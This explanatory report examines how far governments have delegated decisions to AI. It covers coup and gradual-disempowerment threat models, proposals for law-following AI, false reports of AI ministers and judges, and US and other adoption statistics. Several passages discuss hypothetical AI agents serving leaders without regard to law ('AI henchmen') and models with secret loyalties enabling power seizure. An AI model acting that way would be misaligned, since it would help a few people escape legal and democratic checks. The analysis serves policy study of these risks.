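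On those other issues, the president's opinion would be a model's guess. If the model settled a million questions a year and he checked ten a week, he would see about one in 2,000. Anyone who could adjust the model could change policy on the rest without his noticing. He would have formal authority over everything but control policy on only a few dozen subjects, so a state could be AI-run even under a powerful ruler.

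Rozenshtein, who according to LawAI now also works at the AI company Anthropic, connects this with the unitary executive theory, a legal doctrine that all executive power belongs to the president. Its supporters on the Supreme Court stress that the whole nation elects him. On that reasoning, a model that applied the president's preferences everywhere would make government more democratic. Rozenshtein thinks this is a reason to reconsider the theory, because disagreement within the government may protect people from tyranny.

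He argues that existing technology is enough, but his main example is much more modest. In 2025 DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. That is level 1, where AI informs. He points out that the same tool could be used to look for signs of disloyalty, but he doesn't report that it has been.

Schneier and Sanders made a related argument in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (February 2025). They wrote that civil servants act as "ballast" because there are so many of them and they usually outlast presidents. A new president who wants different behaviour has to persuade or replace them. If AI replaced them, one changed instruction could redirect a welfare programme towards a favoured group or turn regulators away from a particular company.

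Schneier and Sanders's evidence that DOGE intended to replace the workforce with machines came from an unnamed official quoted in The Washington Post, so it doesn't establish what the government had decided. Their argument about ballast doesn't depend on DOGE, though, and also applies to a president elected to fix a cruel policy. They accept that AI could help such a president act quickly, and they favour using it openly and gradually to support public servants. The next president could repair a fast-changing government more easily, provided there was still a fair election.

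### How this differs from gradual disempowerment

The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could leave nobody in control, without anyone intending it. A coup, by contrast, puts a small group in control, and somebody has to give orders that people would once have refused. The plotters may not intend a coup from the start, however. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would begin by seeking much more moderate power.

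Automating an army could take years, but a leader who controlled the automated army could then seize power in days. Greater control over the civil service might come sooner. Rozenshtein told Executive Functions that this control would need only the AI of the next three to five years, whereas Davidson and colleagues assume far more capable systems.

Real events could combine the two. In a scenario that 80,000 Hours discussed with Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, elections continue as scheduled and voters choose whoever offers them the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. A government could also automate its security forces for ordinary reasons, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, and a later leader could then misuse them.

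Some safeguards help with only one of these dangers. Auditing models for secret loyalties and dividing control of military AI among several officials would make a coup harder, but neither would stop a legislature from lawfully automating one benefits office after another. Giving citizens shares in AI companies would help people who had lost their wages, but a ruler with a loyal AI army could confiscate the shares.

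Keeping human officials in important posts preserves both the ability to refuse orders and the skills to run the state. Other measures involve a trade-off between checking leaders and avoiding dependence on AI. In an interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government access to the best AI. A court or legislature with its own system could challenge a president more effectively, but it might also come to rely on AI for its own decisions.

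### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their superiors without regard to the law. It proposes that governments instead use agents designed to refuse illegal orders, at least in sensitive work such as policing, prisons and the armed forces. Developers wouldn't have to translate every statute into code, because current models can read and reason about laws. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places such proposals in an emerging field called "legal alignment".

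O'Keefe and colleagues use the example of a prison warden to show why AI staff should refuse to break the law. To punish a disrespectful prisoner, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person, the medical staff didn't know about the forgery, and the state may be immune. Letting people sue the government in such cases would help, but an AI that refused to forge the note would prevent the injury.

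O'Keefe and colleagues would rather have AI agents follow the law than a company's own ethical rules, which many citizens may not share. But an AI that only followed the law would carry out a cruel order that was legal, whereas some human officials would refuse. A ruler with a loyal legislature could also change the law before giving the order. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that developers cannot yet guarantee that an AI agent will obey the law, even if everyone wants it to.

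A leader could also try to remove the safeguard, and 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* raises this as a general problem. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government can't rewrite its contracts with AI suppliers on its own, so terms that forbid misuse should be harder to remove. But it can pressure the suppliers. The LawAI agenda lists attempts by the US government to coerce AI companies into dropping safeguards against government misuse.

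### Who decides what is unlawful

Most officials would recognise an order to murder a journalist as illegal. Orders are harder to judge when a president, a legislature and a court disagree about who has the power to give them.

The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, the president's lawyers could declare an order lawful and the agents would carry it out. If agents could reject them, software could overrule an elected president on a point of law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require that agents be able to do this.

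An AI agent could instead predict how a court would rule, ignoring improper influences on the result, such as hidden evidence or the hope of a pardon. But many legal limits on a president never come before a court, so it is hard to predict how one would rule on them. If agents followed actual rulings, one judge could change the behaviour of every government AI agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

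Yoon's order shows why this choice matters. The South Korean constitution lets a president declare martial law in some emergencies, and the Constitutional Court ruled on his declaration four months later, but the soldiers had only a few hours to decide whether to obey. Robots would have obeyed if they followed the president's interpretation, but might well have refused if they relied on a prediction of the court's ruling, since all eight judges eventually found against him.

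A narrower rule could avoid some of this difficulty. Davidson and colleagues recommend separately prohibiting actions that could help a coup without being clearly illegal. A rule against using force to stop a legislature from voting would have covered the order to drag lawmakers out, without requiring a robot to decide whether martial law was valid. Such a rule would be much harder to write for an AI benefits office that a minister had told to interpret "disabled" more strictly.

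## Exaggerated and false reports of AI-run government

Journalists have reported an AI minister in Albania, an AI judge in Estonia and an AI prosecutor in China. Albania had a chatbot, Estonia had a plan to automate paperwork, and China had a research project. None of these was an official who decided cases. People who believe such reports will think governments are handing over power much faster than they are, and those who have been fooled a few times may stop noticing the automation that does happen.

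### Four questions for any report

Four questions are usually enough to check a report of this kind: what legal power does the system hold, who signs its decisions, how many decisions has it made, and can anyone appeal against them or switch the system off?

The answers about signatures and appeals also show which of the five levels of delegation a system belongs to. The number of decisions is often the quickest to check, because an office that runs a working service nearly always has figures. The UAE's programme for AI agents, for example, has a target but no published count of decisions.

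These questions only test formal authority. They can refute a report of an AI minister, but they can't rule out that a prime minister or another human minister relies on a chatbot in private.

### Albania's minister for tenders

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet with an AI member called Diella. It would oversee all public procurement, meaning everything the state buys from private firms, and make the process "100% incorruptible", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025). The law firm Akin Gump's AI policy tracker reported in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) that the new "Minister for Public Procurement" would assess each bid independently.

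A presidential decree of 12 September only made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Three days later the president appointed 16 ministers, and Diella was not among them, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. It could hardly have been, because the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025).

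Diella helped people find the right form, which is useful customer service but not a minister's work. Semini (2025) reported that it started in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents, and that the government developed it with Microsoft. By September it had logged 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to a profile by the Albanian Government. The website's existing software still produced the documents.

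Rama was open about the limits at a startup event that September, where he said that "the AI minister will not make decisions for us", according to a transcript from the Albanian Government. He was willing to delegate carrying out decisions, but not making them. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist it interviewed called the system "just a chatbot".

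Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike out the decrees' passages on the virtual minister, and on 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges refused. A reader who saw only the Albanian Daily News headline, *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026), might conclude that the court had approved an AI minister.

But the judges held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, according to the notice printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). They declined the lawmakers' request to review the appointment partly because they found no actual constitutional office-holder to review. The decrees also created no new ministry, according to the report on the full decision in Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39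 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026).

Diella has no legal power of its own, and Rama answers for it and could presumably switch it off. The government does not appear to have published any tender that Diella decided. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that, as late as August 2026, Rama was still saying Diella would eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate bids, and the government had not fully explained how.

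Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, although nobody has been indicted, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. The case shows a weakness in the original promise, because the people who write the software's criteria and maintain it can take bribes even if the software cannot. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the actor Anila Bisha has also sued the government, saying she never agreed to lend Diella her face and voice.

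### Estonia's robot judge

In March 2019 Wired magazine reported that Estonia's justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge". Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz* reported that it would settle claims under €7,000, that the losing side could appeal to a human judge, and that the project was at an early stage. Such a court would operate at level 4. Other headlines were less cautious, including Law360 Canada's *Estonia set to introduce ‘AI judge’ in small claims court*.

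In February 2022, nearly three years after the Wired article, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called it misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry did have two machine-learning projects, one that transcribed hearings and one that removed names from published judgments. An article in the yearbook of the Supreme Court of Estonia proposed more uses of AI in the courts, but mainly to start a discussion among the people who worked there.

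The robot judge fails on all four questions because nobody had built it. It had no legal power, signed nothing, decided no cases and had no off switch. By the time of the denial, the story was already established in academic writing. Some researchers had presented Estonia as the first jurisdiction to introduce AI judges, and legal scholars have since discussed whether its AI judges are lawful.

### AI candidates and AI chief executives

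Several "AI candidates" have run for office, but the name on the ballot has generally been a person's. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in greater Tokyo, using posters of a robot and promising to let AI shape policy. He came third with about 4,000 votes. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott ran in Brighton as "AI Steve", a chatbot that talked to voters and collected their ideas. He won 179 votes and, if elected, would have sat in parliament himself.

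Victor Miller went further that year in Cheyenne, Wyoming. He promised to leave the decisions to a chatbot called VIC, built on OpenAI's technology, if he was elected mayor. Election officials put Miller's name on the ballot, not the bot's, and 327 people voted for him. If he had won, he would have held all the formal authority and the bot would have held most of the effective authority, so his was the only one of these campaigns to propose anything like an AI-run government. OpenAI acted against the bot during the campaign because the company's rules forbade political campaigning, which suggests that a software supplier could have disabled the system making the mayor's decisions.

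Argentina's proposal on AI-run companies is about who may manage a company. It appears in this section mainly because *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (O'Connell, 2026) misleadingly placed it beside the idea of "a world run by machines". An AI chief executive could hire staff and sign contracts, as a human one can, but couldn't levy a tax, refuse a visa or send anyone to prison. Companies without human managers would matter a good deal to Critch's story of a production web that no longer needs people, but they would count as AI-run government only if the state hired them to make its decisions.

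### Chinese prosecutors and citizen scores

In December 2021 the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese researchers had developed an AI "prosecutor" that could charge people with crimes with more than 97% accuracy. The researchers had trained it on about 17,000 past cases, and a prosecutors' office in Shanghai's Pudong district had tested it. The system matched a description of a case to one of eight common charges, such as dangerous driving or credit card fraud.

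Choosing the right label for a case that someone has already investigated and written up is a small part of a prosecutor's job. Deciding whether to believe the witnesses and whether to prosecute at all is harder. There appears to be no public record of the system ever charging anyone. China's highest court later ruled, in December 2022, that AI may assist judges but must not decide cases in their place, though the ruling did not cover prosecutors.

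The claim that China gives every citizen a single "social credit score" has reached far more people. In October 2018, US Vice-President Mike Pence described the system as an attempt to control virtually every part of human life. The Chinese government's 2014 plan for social credit, however, covered a loose collection of blacklists, company records and local experiments. A few cities, such as Rongcheng, gave residents points, and a private company, Ant, ran a separate score for its own customers. Foreign reports often merged these into one national number. Legal scholars corrected the story mainly by translating the regulations, which contain no such number.

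One part of the system was real, large and automatic. Chinese courts keep a list of people who have not complied with a judgment, often an order to pay a debt, and booking systems refuse to sell those people plane tickets. By the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets. A judge must first rule against the person, and the software then applies a fixed rule, so no AI assesses anyone's character. Unlike the imaginary score, though, the automatic refusals can do real harm to someone who is listed only because of a clerical error.

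### "Already a reality"

Some articles announce that AI rule has arrived, without focusing on individual officials. The headline of *Klar eller ej* (Jensen, 2026), published in the Danish newspaper Arbejderen in July, translates as "Ready or not: AI rule is already a reality". The summary underneath is much more careful. It describes AI systems taking over functions in areas from warfare to welfare. It warns that autonomous government could escape human control, but does not claim that this has happened.

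The article opens with the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government. In April the agency published plans to automate a million working hours a year, after losing nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. A full-time federal employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year, so the plan amounts to

1,000,000 / 2,080 ≈ 480 jobs.

That is a lot for one agency, but it is about one in 6,000 jobs in the US government, which has nearly three million employees. Hours saved are also a poor measure of power, because an agency could save thousands by letting AI file invoices without delegating any decision that affects a citizen. On the four questions, this example has no new legal power, no count of decisions and no change in who signs.

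The article also raises a more serious matter, military targeting. A photo caption states that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System helped find bombing targets in the war against Iran. If officers approve each target in a few seconds, the system could have a great deal of authority in practice, and an investigation should look at how often they reject one. (The caption also wrongly calls Microsoft "Mark Zuckerberg's firm"; Zuckerberg runs Meta.) AI's influence on official decisions is growing, as the article reports, but the headline presents this trend as already complete.

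### How such stories arise and last

Politicians can gain publicity by announcing an AI minister. Rama told the startup audience that none of the 16 human ministers he had appointed had interested the international media, while Diella brought five or six requests a day. "We have stolen the news," he said. In October 2025 he announced that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for members of parliament.

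The avatar may have brought him political benefits as well as attention. The Loop's *Albania's AI minister* argues that an avatar lets a leader display honesty in the area where the public trusts him least, and protects him from blame when a tender goes wrong. The decree makes him legally responsible, but voters may judge him by the avatar instead. The communications scholar Artan Fuga told DW that the opposition in parliament also ended up debating the avatar instead of the government's programme.

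Reporters can also make a plan sound like an existing service through small changes in wording, without writing anything plainly false. "The ministry has asked an official to design a robot judge" becomes "Estonia is set to introduce one", and a year later a conference speaker remembers Estonia as having one.

Repetition then makes a weak story look well supported. Tangermann's *Estonia is Building a “Robot Judge” to Help Clear Legal Backlog* and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) used nearly identical sentences, and both relied on Wired. Articles that copy one source are no stronger evidence than that source. Policy trackers add to the problem because their compilers often write an entry on the day of an announcement. Akin Gump's entry on Diella carries the date of Rama's speech, one day before the first decree, and its title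 for Diella differs from the one the government now uses, Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

Translation removes the clues that would have told a reader in the original language that a story was satire. In early December 2025 a Croatian satirical site joked that police had arrested Diella for taking a bribe of 14 bitcoins. The Pravda network, about 90 websites that automatically translate and republish pro-Kremlin material, ran the joke as news in several languages, according to *How “Diella” Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026). Days later the speaker of Russia's lower house, Vyacheslav Volodin, told the story to President Vladimir Putin as evidence of the dangers of AI. Karaj's article carefully corrects the story, but it too describes Diella as a minister "responsible for public procurement".

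Corrections don't spread well, partly because they are dull. A headline about a robot judge interests people everywhere, while a ministry's denial interests mainly those who already had doubts. People can also go on believing the original claim after an official has moved on to a different subject. In September 2026 Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. That describes the website assistant fairly well, but listeners who remember the first announcement will probably think he was describing the minister's progress.

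### Automation that few people noticed

The ministry that denied building a robot judge described a larger plan in the same statement. It thought that Estonia's payment order procedure could become fully automatic. Creditors use this procedure to ask a court to order a debtor to pay without a full trial. Around half of all civil cases take this route, and the law firm NJORD counted 45,566 such cases in 2020. By 2022 software already generated and sent all the documents, which needed no signature, but court officials still ran the procedure.

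Payment orders do much better on the four questions than the robot judge did. They have a basis in law, an unsigned document with legal force, tens of thousands of cases a year and a way for the debtor to object. If the ministry completed its plan, software would operate at about level 4 and handle far more cases than a small-claims pilot was likely to. The procedure is easy to automate because it is simple and needs little judgement, which is also why few journalists wrote about it.

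Rama made a similar announcement at the startup event. He said a new platform would process all applications for startup grants "not through our bureaucracy but through artificial intelligence", and applicants would be able to see who had won and why. The audience asked about Diella, the virtual minister, rather than the platform. Rama did not say whether an official would have to approve the AI's ranking, so the platform could be level 3 or 4. Either would be a bigger delegation than anything Diella is known to have done.

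Dismissing every report as publicity is also a mistake. Diella was a chatbot, but Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asked whether the country's wider use of AI was creating a surveillance state without oversight. Australia's averaging of welfare recipients' incomes had no avatar or publicized launch, yet it produced hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts. As a rough guide, the systems most worth checking are those that send decisions to individuals, such as debt notices.

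### The effect on estimates of speed

Under the four questions, none of the reports of an AI judge in 2019, an AI prosecutor in 2021 and an AI minister in 2025 counts as a step towards an AI-run state, so they do not form a trend. Someone who read only the headlines might reasonably see three such steps in six years and expect an AI head of government by the early 2030s.

The main risk scenarios do not depend on these stories. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *AI 2027* both came out before Rama announced Diella. The Estonian and Chinese reports were already available, but Kulveit and colleagues argue from the incentives that states face, and *AI 2027* bases its dates on trends in AI and guesses about how officials would behave. *Plan A* appeared after Diella, but its dates are targets. Correcting the false reports does remove some of the most vivid examples a reader might cite in support of the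 scenarios.

The damage is greater in legal scholarship and public debate, where people have cited the robot judge as a precedent. A legislator who believes that Estonia has run an AI court since 2019 may conclude that the technology is safe, or that her own country is years behind. Either belief could lead her to delegate sooner, so a false report of adoption could help cause real adoption. There is no good evidence of how often this happens.

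False reports exaggerate how senior a role AI has in government, since an AI minister is more newsworthy than an AI clerk. People also underestimate how many ordinary decisions software already handles, because they overlook routine systems. These two errors don't offset each other, because they concern different parts of the state. Counts of actual uses avoid most of both errors, provided that they separate systems used to answer questions from those used to refuse claims.

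## How much governments have used AI since 2023

Government use of AI has grown fast since 2023. The American federal list of AI uses grew fivefold in two years, and the share of American public employees who use AI at work rose from 17% to 43%. Most recorded use is staff looking things up, summarising and drafting, which fall within the two lowest levels of delegation. The counts, surveys and trials below measure tools, users and minutes saved, but not how many official decisions AI made.

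### The American inventories

American federal agencies list their uses of AI every year, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines the lists into a use-case inventory. Each entry is one use of AI for one purpose, such as a voicebot for a veterans' call centre. The latest inventory came out in April 2026 and covers 2025. It has 3,611 entries, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

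| Inventory | Uses listed | Uses flagged as risky |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3,611 | 445 (12.3%) |
| 2024, as of January 2025 | 2,133 | 351 (16.5%) |
| 2023 | About 700 | No comparable figure |

The 2023 figure comes from TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI*, and the 2024 figure from the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

Government Executive reported that the number of AI use cases grew 105% in 2025, while other outlets reported about 70%. The higher figure starts from a 2024 total of 1,757, which probably comes from an earlier version of the inventory. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) dates that version to 16 December, and the count had reached 2,133 five weeks later. The lower figure is better because it compares two fuller lists.

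Many of the entries are not in use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that nearly 60% of those with a known status were in pilot or pre-pilot stages. Agencies had retired roughly 9% of all entries. That leaves perhaps a third in full operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) lists 1,818 as deployed or piloted, about half the total.

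The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where rivalry with other states creates the strongest pressure to delegate decisions to AI. According to Brookings, it doesn't cover AI that DOGE deployed either. Five large agencies have supplied over half the entries in each of the past three years, while 11 small agencies together listed 60 uses in 2025.

### How definitions change the trend

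NASA listed 18 AI uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025. The agency had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the increase was not due to a major change in NASA's actual use. Excluding NASA, the federal total rose about 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186.

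A year earlier, the definition of research had lowered the totals. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that clearer rules had cut their 2024 totals (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). So part of the growth in 2025 may only reverse an artificial fall. In a separate review, GAO told 15 agencies to correct other faults in their early inventories by adding required information and bringing the data into line with the guidance.

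Some reporting rules hide growth instead. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses that an agency can report once for the whole organisation, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and generating code. An agency can therefore report drafting letters with a chatbot once, whether 50 employees do it or 50,000. A small team's experiment with satellite images gets its own entry. FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. The total of 3,611 does not show growth on that scale.

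GAO's own count is narrower but more consistent. GAO followed 11 agencies and confirmed with each which entries used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Those entries rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while all AI uses at the same agencies rose from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI's share of the entries grew from about 6% to 25%. But 159 of the 282 had not got past acquisition or development, including 84 at the first stage, where an agency has documented a need. About 61% of the generative AI entries supported internal work such as improving documents and finding information, and 15% concerned government services.

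### When AI is "the principal basis"

Agencies have to separately flag AI uses that affect what happens to people, which are the uses that matter most for an AI-run state. In 2024, these included AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced this standard with a "high-impact" category for AI that serves as "the principal basis" for an outcome.

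Suppose AI recommends that an office refuse a disability claim, and a caseworker signs the refusal. The case would have met the old test because the recommendation influences the outcome. Under the new test, the agency can argue that the caseworker's judgement is the principal basis for the decision. It can then leave this level 3 arrangement out of the high-impact count without showing how carefully the caseworker reviewed the claim.

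The change has had a modest effect so far. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses gained the label. The share of flagged uses fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because NASA added hundreds of research entries, only one of them high-impact.

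Agencies also put 110 uses in a new category for AI that they would normally presume to be high-impact but decided was not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). If agencies follow that advice, they could use AI on many more job applications without raising the count of high-impact uses.

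A use of AI can be labelled high-impact even if AI doesn't make the decision. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including a tool that summarises clinical data. A wrong summary could harm a patient, but a doctor still chooses the treatment. More detail would help to separate such cases from those in which AI decides, but more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lack some of the risk information that OMB requires.

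### Counts from other governments

New Zealand's latest *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)*, by the Government Digital Delivery Agency, found 545 uses in 59 organisations, up from 272 in 70 organisations in the previous survey. The average rose from about four uses per organisation to about nine. Only 167 of the 545 uses (31%) were operational, close to the American share. AI agents were the third most common technology, after generative AI and language processing. Most uses were meant to help government employees, although more than half also supported public services directly or indirectly.

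In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each. In a National Archives survey from late 2025, 87% of 175 Australian government agencies said they used AI, according to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work* (2026). The surveys are two years apart, so the figures don't show that Australia is far ahead. The share of agencies using AI also stops being informative once nearly all of them have some, because an agency where one team uses a chatbot counts the same as one that uses AI in every office. Only 15% of the Australian agencies used AI to manage their information.

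### How many officials use it

Staff surveys show how far AI has spread better than inventories do. The polling company Gallup asks public and private employees in the United States the same questions. Makridis reported in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that at the end of 2025, 43% of public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41% of private employees. The public figure was 17% in mid-2023 and 28% in mid-2024. At the end of 2025, 25% of private employees and 21% of public employees used AI daily or several times a week. Smart Cities Dive puts that share of public employees at 10% in 2023, so it roughly doubled.

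Governments have therefore kept up with companies on average, which is surprising given their slow procurement. One explanation is that officials have desk jobs, where AI is most useful, more often than company employees do. But in finance, 40% of employees used AI frequently, almost twice the share in government. Managers also seem to matter. In public bodies that had adopted AI, 65% of staff with strongly supportive managers used it frequently, compared with 37% of those with little support. Supportive managers may also work in offices where AI is more useful, so this gap doesn't show how much changing managers would increase use.

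By August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at least a few times a year and 32% at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those figures combine the public and private sectors, but AI use among public employees has probably risen too.

The Pentagon reports the fastest growth of all. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that the number of its people using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million, about 43% of them, in June 2026 (Rogelberg 2026, *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*). Uptake can jump within months once a large organisation gives everyone access. But the figures don't distinguish people who tried a tool once from people who use one all day. Rogelberg compares the Pentagon's use with a Census Bureau estimate that 19.5% of American companies used AI in May 2026. This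 makes the Pentagon look further ahead than it is, because the 43% is a share of people and the 19.5% is a share of firms, most of which are small.

An international survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries gives much higher numbers. Of those surveyed, 74% used AI, according to Euronews (2026). Only 18% thought their governments used it very effectively. In Saudi Arabia, about two-thirds said they used AI every day, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026). Google, which has an interest in governments buying AI, sponsored the survey, as ITIF's *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026) discloses.

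The samples for each country are also small. The British one had 345 people, 136 of them in national government, according to Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption*. Even if the samples were random, the usual margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for the British public sector and 8 for national government. The survey can support broad findings, such as that Saudi officials report heavier use than British ones, but it can't rank countries with similar results. Its results also can't be compared directly with Gallup's, because Gallup asked different questions and used a different sample.

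### Minutes saved

Officials' estimates of the time AI saves vary a great deal. A State Department official said in October 2026 that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saved people an average of about two hours a week, as Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. Michael said that AI can draft one of the Pentagon's mandatory reports to Congress in five hours instead of 200. That would be a saving of 97.5%, but the 200 hours is his figure for what the work "would otherwise" have taken. Another Pentagon official said that a short-staffed team had used AI to write its best report in five years, but did not say which report, so outsiders can't judge it.

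In autumn 2025, Britain's civil service asked staff for the first time whether AI saved them an hour or more a week, and 27% said yes, according to *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026). The survey drew 343,961 responses, so chance errors are tiny, although people may misjudge how much time they save. If those who said yes each saved exactly an hour and everyone else saved nothing, the average would be about 16 minutes a week. The true average could be much higher, because the question set no upper limit.

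The differences between departments are more relevant to an AI-run state. In the science and technology ministry, which promotes AI in government, 57% reported saving an hour. The figure was 22% at both the tax authority and the Department for Work and Pensions, which decide millions of individual cases, and 6.5% at the Scottish courts service. Staff were least likely to report saving an hour in some of the offices with the most power over individuals. This could be because casework software is old and tightly controlled, or because the work leaves less room for a general chatbot. The survey is weak evidence about automated decisions, because an office could automate its cases without its staff noticing that they had saved time.

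The largest British trial gave Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, to 20,000 officials for the last three months of 2024. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a 37-hour week. The Government Digital Service, which ran the trial, relied on users' own estimates, and people who enjoy a tool may overestimate its benefits. Users may also spend the time they save on a draft correcting it or doing unnecessary work.

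The Department for Business and Trade studied its own pilot more closely, combining surveys and diaries with observed tasks. It gave out 1,000 Copilot licences over the same three months, mostly to volunteers. In small tests, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well. The department found no robust evidence that the time people saved had made them more productive, but it had collected little data on that question.

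Both trials tested software from late 2024, and models have become much better since. The trials still show why self-reported time savings need checking, because a saving can look large before anyone has measured what the office produced with the extra time. Gallup's figures for American employees are also a reason for caution. In May 2026, 65% of staff in organisations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work got done there.

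### Fewer people to check the work

Staff cuts can push an office towards more delegation even if the AI saves little time. Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI tools to do the work "and then report back to us", which would be level 4 or 5 if the work included official decisions. But he was talking mainly about IT and security, and he would give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. At the same event, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop. Rojas's remark is evidence that one official feels pressure to delegate, but it doesn't show that his department has removed human review from anyone's case.

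The General Services Administration's plan to automate a million working hours a year also followed deep staff cuts. Like the UAE's announcements, it should be treated as a target until the agency publishes what it has automated. An agency that has already lost the staff who did a task will find it hard to tell how much work the AI saved, because some of the work may have stopped.

The federal government has few specialists who could check its AI systems. In its April 2026 report, Brookings counted only 160 advertisements since the start of 2025 for full-time federal jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which details of the developer are available. To supervise a contractor well, an agency needs someone who understands the product.

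Workforce statistics can't yet show whether AI has replaced officials. Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026), in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, studied American federal agencies from early 2019 to late 2024. They measured each agency's exposure to AI as

A = Σ wₒ·aₒ,

where wₒ is the share of its staff in occupation o, and aₒ is a fixed score for how well AI's abilities match the tasks in that occupation. Suppose mechanics score 0.2 and analysts 0.8. An agency with equal numbers of each has an exposure of 0.5. If analysts grow to 60% of the staff, exposure rises to 0.56, even if nobody in the building has ever opened a chatbot.

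Pieroni and Rossello Roig found that when an agency's exposure to AI rose, its share of routine clerical, administrative and manual jobs tended to fall, while expert roles expanded. They interpret this as agencies reallocating work rather than eliminating it. They stress that exposure measures which jobs people hold, not whether they use AI, so the pattern can't show that AI caused the change. The data end before the cuts of 2025, which makes them a useful baseline for studying what happened next.

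### Where the measured uses fall on the five levels

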